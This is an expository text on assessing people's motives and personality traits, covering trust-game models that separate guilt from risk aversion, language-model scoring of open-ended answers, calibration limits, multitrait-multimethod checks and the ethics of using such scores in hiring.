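Simulated players behave as the assessor's theory predicts, so these figures hold only if the theory is right. Stanley and colleagues first checked their method with simulated players, then had people predict the choices of artificial players with preset preferences, and finally studied people playing with each other. Nobody knows a real player's true motives, so at this last stage an assessor has to use other checks, such as whether the scores predict behaviour in a task left out of the scoring and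 whether they are similar when the person retakes the test on another day.

### When one person has several motives

Sorting people with mixed motives into types can produce confident mistakes. Suppose a program assumes that risk-averse players take the safe option in 90% of lotteries and that all other players take it in 50%. If one player takes it in 70 of 100 lotteries, the program would put the odds at about 1,260 to 1 against risk aversion. If another takes it in 75, the odds would be about 47 to 1 in favour, even though the two players behave almost identically and neither fits either type.

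*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) estimates what share of players belong to types such as altruists and conditional cooperators. This kind of analysis can describe a group well, but it assigns each person a single type. To describe someone who is both kind and calculating, an assessor has to estimate the strength of each motive. Stanley and colleagues found that a model with graded motives outperformed more than 15,000 type-based models at matching people's predictions of other players. The finding concerns how people judge others, so it is only indirect evidence about the motives themselves.

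Measuring strengths takes more data. Two of the four invented players described earlier behaved the same way in ordinary and final rounds, although one was twice as agreeable as the other and also slightly risk-averse. If the log-odds of choosing the safe option equal the strength of risk aversion, the more agreeable player takes it 62% of the time and the other 50%. These rates, together with the results from the game, are enough to calculate all three strengths for both players. But it would take about 100 lotteries, on average, for the evidence to favour the correct rate by 20 to 1.

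### Estimating guilt, planning and risk aversion together

*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) estimated several tendencies at once from a ten-round trust game. In each round, the investor received 20 units, and the experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent to the trustee. The 93 investors were healthy. Of the trustees, 55 had borderline personality disorder, which often makes relationships unstable, and 38 did not.

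If an investor sends $x$ and gets back $y$, the model values the result at

$$u = m - \alpha \max(m - t,\, 0), \qquad m = \omega(20 - x) + y, \qquad t = 3x - y$$

Here $t$ is the trustee's payoff and $m$ is the investor's own payoff, with the money she kept multiplied by $\omega$. The guilt parameter $\alpha$ measures how much she dislikes coming out ahead. Hula and colleagues call $\omega$ risk aversion, because an investor with $\omega$ above 1 values money she keeps more than money she gets back. A planning parameter sets how many rounds ahead a player looks, from one to four. Players who plan further ahead can build trust to exploit it later, or anticipate that their partner will do so. Four other parameters describe irritation, expectations about the partner's irritation, reasoning about the partner's beliefs, and randomness.

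To see how guilt and risk aversion can be confused, suppose an investor expects to get back a third of the tripled amount, which is exactly what she sent:

| Investor | Keeps all 20 | Sends 10 | Sends 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt, $\omega = 1$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Some guilt ($\alpha = 0.4$), $\omega = 1$ | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| No guilt, cautious ($\omega = 1.4$) | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Some guilt and cautious | 16.8 | 22.4 | 20 |
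| No guilt, bold ($\omega = 0.8$) | 16 | 18 | 20 |

If investors could only keep everything or send everything, the guilty, cautious investor and the bold one would both usually send it, for different reasons. When they can also send half, the cautious investor prefers that, while the bold one still sends everything. Adding response options can therefore separate motives that lead to the same choice when there are only two.

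The fitted model gave the investors' actual choices a typical probability of 43%, compared with 20% for guessing among five levels of investment. But it used seven parameters to explain ten choices per person, and flexible models fit better even when they are wrong. Hula and colleagues corrected for this with a version of the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The model scored 20.1, compared with 32.2 for guessing. With the larger, standard penalty, it would score 32.9, slightly worse than guessing, so the evidence for all seven parameters depends heavily on the choice of penalty.

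The researchers also tested recovery by generating new games from people's estimated parameters and fitting the model again. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, counts a value as recovered if the new estimate is the same value or an adjacent one. This test is lenient for guilt, which has only three possible values. If all values were equally common, random guesses would pass 78% of the time for guilt, compared with 34% for risk aversion, which has eight values.

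The test found four main problems:

- Irritable players looked calm if nothing in the game irritated them.
- The estimates of whether investors expected irritable partners were unreliable.
- Investors' choices looked less random than they were.
- When trustees believed that investors were very cautious, the model often misjudged that belief.

Very cautious investors are also hard to assess. If someone invests little throughout the game, the researcher may learn about almost none of her tendencies except risk aversion. Her choices show little about her guilt because she never gives the trustee much to return.

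In *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (2021), Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues used the model with 784 people aged 14 to 25. In their recovery test, most errors for risk aversion were only one step on the scale. But people with higher estimates for risk aversion also tended to have higher estimates for guilt (a rank correlation of 0.34). The two traits may really occur together, or the model may confuse them. Guilt makes an investor send more and risk aversion makes her send less, so an error in one estimate can offset an error in the other. Simulating players whose guilt and risk aversion are unrelated would test this. If their estimates still correlated, the model would be creating at least part of the link.

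The "risk aversion" parameter $\omega$ may instead measure attachment to money already in hand, because an investor with a high $\omega$ undervalues returned money even when she is certain to get it. Hula and colleagues recommend comparing the parameter with other measures of risk preference, and a separate lottery task would provide one. *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* describes a model with separate parameters for risk in general and risk from other people. General risk aversion was associated with less trust in every condition, and the results suggest that fear of a partner's spite is distinct from social risk aversion.

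### Questions that give a trait an outlet

A well-chosen question can make text more informative, as an extra task can for a game. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because people's answers contained more information relevant to the trait.

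Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, showed 374 people, most of them working adults, a picture of numbered characters. Participants said which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least. These questions gave sociable people plenty to talk about but gave participants little reason to show imagination or an interest in art. The best correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.47 for extraversion and 0.16 for openness.

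Yang and Li suggest assessing openness by asking for alternative interpretations, imagined versions of events, artistic preferences and unusual points of view. For example, an assessor could ask what else might be happening in a picture, or how a scene would change if one character left. Yang and Li have not yet tested such prompts.

An assessor also needs to know whether an answer describes the speaker. Between 82% and 91% of answers did when the question was about the speaker at work, with family or with friends. Fewer than 4% did when it was about characters the speaker liked or disliked, because people mostly described ideals and rules of conduct. A language model classified the answers, and no human coder checked its classifications.

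### Scoring from explicit cues

Yang and Li compared two ways of using a language model to score the answers. In direct scoring, the model read everything and gave each trait a score. In cue-based scoring, it listed the evidence for each trait, noting which question had prompted it, how clear it was and whether it described the speaker or an ideal. A statistical model trained on other participants' questionnaire scores then turned the cues into trait scores. The table shows the correlations with the questionnaire when the language model was DeepSeek 3.2.

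| Trait | Direct score | Cue score before training | Cue score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Before training, the cue scores were no more accurate on average than the direct scores, so listing the cues apparently added little by itself. Yang and Li warn that their comparison can't separate the effect of the cues from the effect of the training. The list is still useful because a person can check which remarks led to a score and remove any that described someone else.

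Tailored scoring also did better than zero-shot scoring in *Unpacking the Validity*, though even the zero-shot scores had some validity. When researchers trained models to reproduce direct evaluations of the answers rather than self-reports, the average correlation was 0.83. Models can therefore learn to judge what an answer contains, but it is harder to get answers that reveal how people see themselves.

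### What calibration can correct

Calibration adjusts a scorer's results to match the scale of the criterion, using people who have both kinds of score. The simplest version multiplies each score $\hat{y}$ by one number and adds another:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{calibrated}} = A + B\hat{y}$$

Each trait needs its own $A$ and $B$. In the multi-partner study, models scored conscientiousness too high and agreeableness too low, so adding the same amount to both scores would have made one of them less accurate.

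Calibration can remove an average error, but it can't make a scorer better at telling people apart, because changing the scale this way leaves the strength of the correlation unchanged. We can see the limit using $R^2$, which compares a scorer's squared errors with those from giving everyone the average. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average and a negative value is worse. After the best possible calibration of this kind, $R^2$ equals the squared correlation:

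| Trait | Direct score, $R^2$ | Best possible $R^2$ after calibration | Trained cue score, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | −0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Openness | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Yang and Li did not calibrate the direct scores, so the middle column is calculated from their correlations. For extraversion, calibration could make direct scoring about as accurate as the more elaborate method. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, it would give almost everyone the average score, which would stop the scores from being less accurate than simply guessing the average.

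An absence of information can also look like bias. Yang and Li found that direct scoring greatly overrated people low in agreeableness or conscientiousness and underrated people high in neuroticism or openness. They suggest that language models avoid extreme scores and favour socially acceptable ones. But on their nine-point scale, giving everyone the group's average would have produced nearly the same errors:

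| Group | Own average score | DeepSeek 3.2's score | Average of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | 2.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Low conscientiousness | 2.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| High neuroticism | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| High openness | 7.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

The model mostly couldn't identify who belonged in these groups. Making its scores more extreme would not help, because many would move in the wrong direction.

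### Comparing several traits and methods

An assessor also has to check that scores for different traits measure different things. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which contains the correlations between several traits measured in several ways. Here is an invented example:

| | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Openness, questionnaire | Agreeableness, text |
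|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness, questionnaire** | 0.15 | | |
| **Agreeableness, text** | **0.30** | 0.10 | |
| **Openness, text** | 0.12 | **0.25** | 0.60 |

The correlations in bold compare two measures of the same trait, and they should be among the highest in the table. But the text scores for agreeableness and openness correlate with each other at 0.60, twice as strongly as either correlates with the questionnaire for the same trait. The text scorer is probably measuring a general impression, such as how well people write.

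In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues found this weakness in scores from job interviews conducted by a chatbot. The scores agreed moderately with human ratings of the same traits, but they depended more on the scoring method than on the individual traits. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

The same check works for motives. If giving in a dictator game and cooperating in the known final round of a repeated game both measure kindness, they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with lottery choices.

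### Withholding a score and reporting behaviour

Sometimes the most accurate result is no score. If a trait has standard deviation $\sigma$ in a group and a calibrated score correlates with the criterion at $r$, people with the same calibrated score still differ by a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

With the trained cue scores, the remaining spread is 90% of the original for extraversion and 99% for openness. The openness score is therefore almost useless for predicting how someone would answer the questionnaire. An assessor could decide in advance to report a score only if it reduces the spread by at least a fifth, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6.

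Yang and Li's method can flag a trait when there isn't enough evidence to score it. With DeepSeek 3.2, it flagged only about 3% of trait scores, so most people must have received an openness score even though those scores were barely related to their own answers. Using measured accuracy to decide whether to score a trait is safer than asking a model whether it has enough evidence, especially since GPT-4o's confidence stayed high when it had very little text.

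An assessor can still report what the person did. "Cooperated in 28 of 30 rounds" is a fact about the player, while "is highly agreeable" is an interpretation. A useful report keeps them apart:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cooperated in 28 of 30 rounds |
| Situation | Five partners, six rounds each, length of the games not announced |
| Possible motives | Kindness, strategy or caution |
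| Missing evidence | No known final round and no lottery task |
| Agreeableness score | Withheld |

Another assessor who thinks strategic players are more common can reinterpret this record. A single agreeableness score would not contain enough information for that.

### Longer tests, hidden purposes and hiring

Extra tasks take time. Zhang and colleagues limited each game to six rounds because early tests suggested that players stayed interested for about ten minutes. At ten minutes per game, playing with five partners already takes about 50 minutes. Lotteries add little time, but each additional final round requires another game.

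Players may also guess what the test measures and try to look kind, so Zhang and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. A researcher who also wants a known final round could announce the length of only some of the games, although players might then wonder why. People can't fully consent beforehand if they don't know the purpose. Zhang and colleagues explained the study afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. An employer would find it hard to hide a test's purpose, because applicants know they are being judged.

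An employer who only wants to know who will help colleagues may not need to know whether that help comes from kindness or the hope of promotion. Sylvara and colleagues had 130 students and 88 working adults type answers to their chatbot. Scores based on those answers improved predictions of organisational citizenship behaviour (voluntary help beyond a person's duties), even after the researchers accounted for self-reported personality.

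The result may not hold for real applicants, because participants reported their own helpfulness and were not applying for a job. A prediction that ignores motive can also fail when incentives change. Someone who helps to get promoted may stop once there is no promotion to win, while someone who helps out of kindness probably won't. An employer who relies on such scores should check them against observed behaviour on the job, and again if the rewards for helping change. Rejected applicants also deserve an accurate explanation. The employer can tell them that the test predicted they would volunteer less help than other candidates, but has no basis for calling them disagreeable.
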